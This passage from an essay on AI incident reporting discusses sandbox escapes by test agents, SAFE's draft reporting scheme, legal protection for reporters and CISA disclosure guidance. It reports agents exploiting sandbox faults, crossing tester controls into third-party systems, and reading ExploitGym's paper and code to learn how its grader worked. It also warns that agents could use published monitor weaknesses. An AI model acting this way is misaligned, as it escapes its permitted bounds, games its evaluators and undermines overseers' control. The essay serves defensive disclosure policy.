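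OpenAI's early warnings are a good argument for Krell's position. Anthropic searched its transcripts only because OpenAI had gone public on 21 July. If OpenAI had told other labs about the Artifactory takeover when it discovered it on 5 July, Anthropic might have started looking two weeks sooner, and Irregular might have checked its connections. This is speculative, since OpenAI's leaders didn't yet understand what they had seen, but a colleague at another lab who had seen something similar could have helped them.

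The practical objection to requiring labs to report every attempt is that there would be too many reports. Agents in hacking tests constantly probe boundaries because that is their task, so the useful cases would be hard to find. Anthropic's August post mentions faults that might be worth sharing. Anthropic found that models had made use of various faults in its sandboxes, none of which led to a compromise outside. It didn't describe the faults or say how many there were, though other labs with similar sandboxes would probably have liked to know what they were.

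A sensible threshold for reporting would be any case where an agent got past a control the tester was relying on, whether or not it reached a third party. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes that each report cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. A tester could complete such a report in an afternoon, and the shared format would let institutes in different countries compare cases.

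### Protection for those who report

SAFE draws on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others report problems in confidence. That system works partly because the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. SAFE has copied the confidentiality but not the waiver, since its draft, as 최 notes, offers no legal protection to companies that report. The alliance hopes that the security industry's habit of sharing will be enough.

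It may not be enough for a lab that several state attorneys general are already investigating. In its slides, the Forum also warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, which suggests that its members' lawyers worry about this too. Legislators could adopt limits like those on the aviation waiver. They could stop regulators from using a near-miss report against the company that filed it, but offer no such protection once an agent has harmed somebody. Even if a report is kept from the public, the lab should always have to tell the victim.

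Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that researchers outside the labs who find flaws in AI systems lack legal protection and a place to report them. It proposes a standard report form, legal wording that developers can adopt, and a central body to pass reports on. Someone like the GitHub user who opened the agent's code in a container would benefit from all three.

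People who report incidents would also need a reply. In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software makers to acknowledge a report within two to three business days, to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, and to avoid fixing flaws without disclosing them. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that CISA itself had just failed to answer a researcher who found the agency's cloud keys in a public repository. The researcher sent nine emails without a reply, and CISA learned of the problem when a reporter called.

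The agencies' recommendations include a security.txt file, a standard page on a website that lists whom to contact. If the third company in Anthropic's July search had published one, Anthropic might have reached it sooner. Labs need a similar way to receive messages, so that a maintainer who suspects a test agent can ask every major lab at once whether the agent is theirs.

### Details that help attackers

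A full public report could create new victims by exposing a flaw that others have not patched, a password that still works or a company with weak defences. SAFE's draft therefore makes its 30-day public report subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. This exception is necessary but very broad, and a lab could use it to withhold embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones. The exception would be harder to abuse if the lab had to list what it left out and say when the reason for withholding it will expire.

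In IT Brew, Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, recommends the familiar practice of telling the people who use the software before telling the public. Once users had been told, most facts about the summer's incidents were harmless to publish. Attackers gain little from knowing the date of a notice, the number of systems reached or the name of a package that PyPI has already removed.

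Weaknesses in monitoring are harder to disclose safely because they can take much longer to fix and future agents may read the report. OpenAI's agents read ExploitGym's public paper and code to work out how the grader functioned, and agents could use a detailed account of what a monitor misses in the same way. It is better for labs and institutes to share those findings with each other confidentially and state publicly that the weakness exists.
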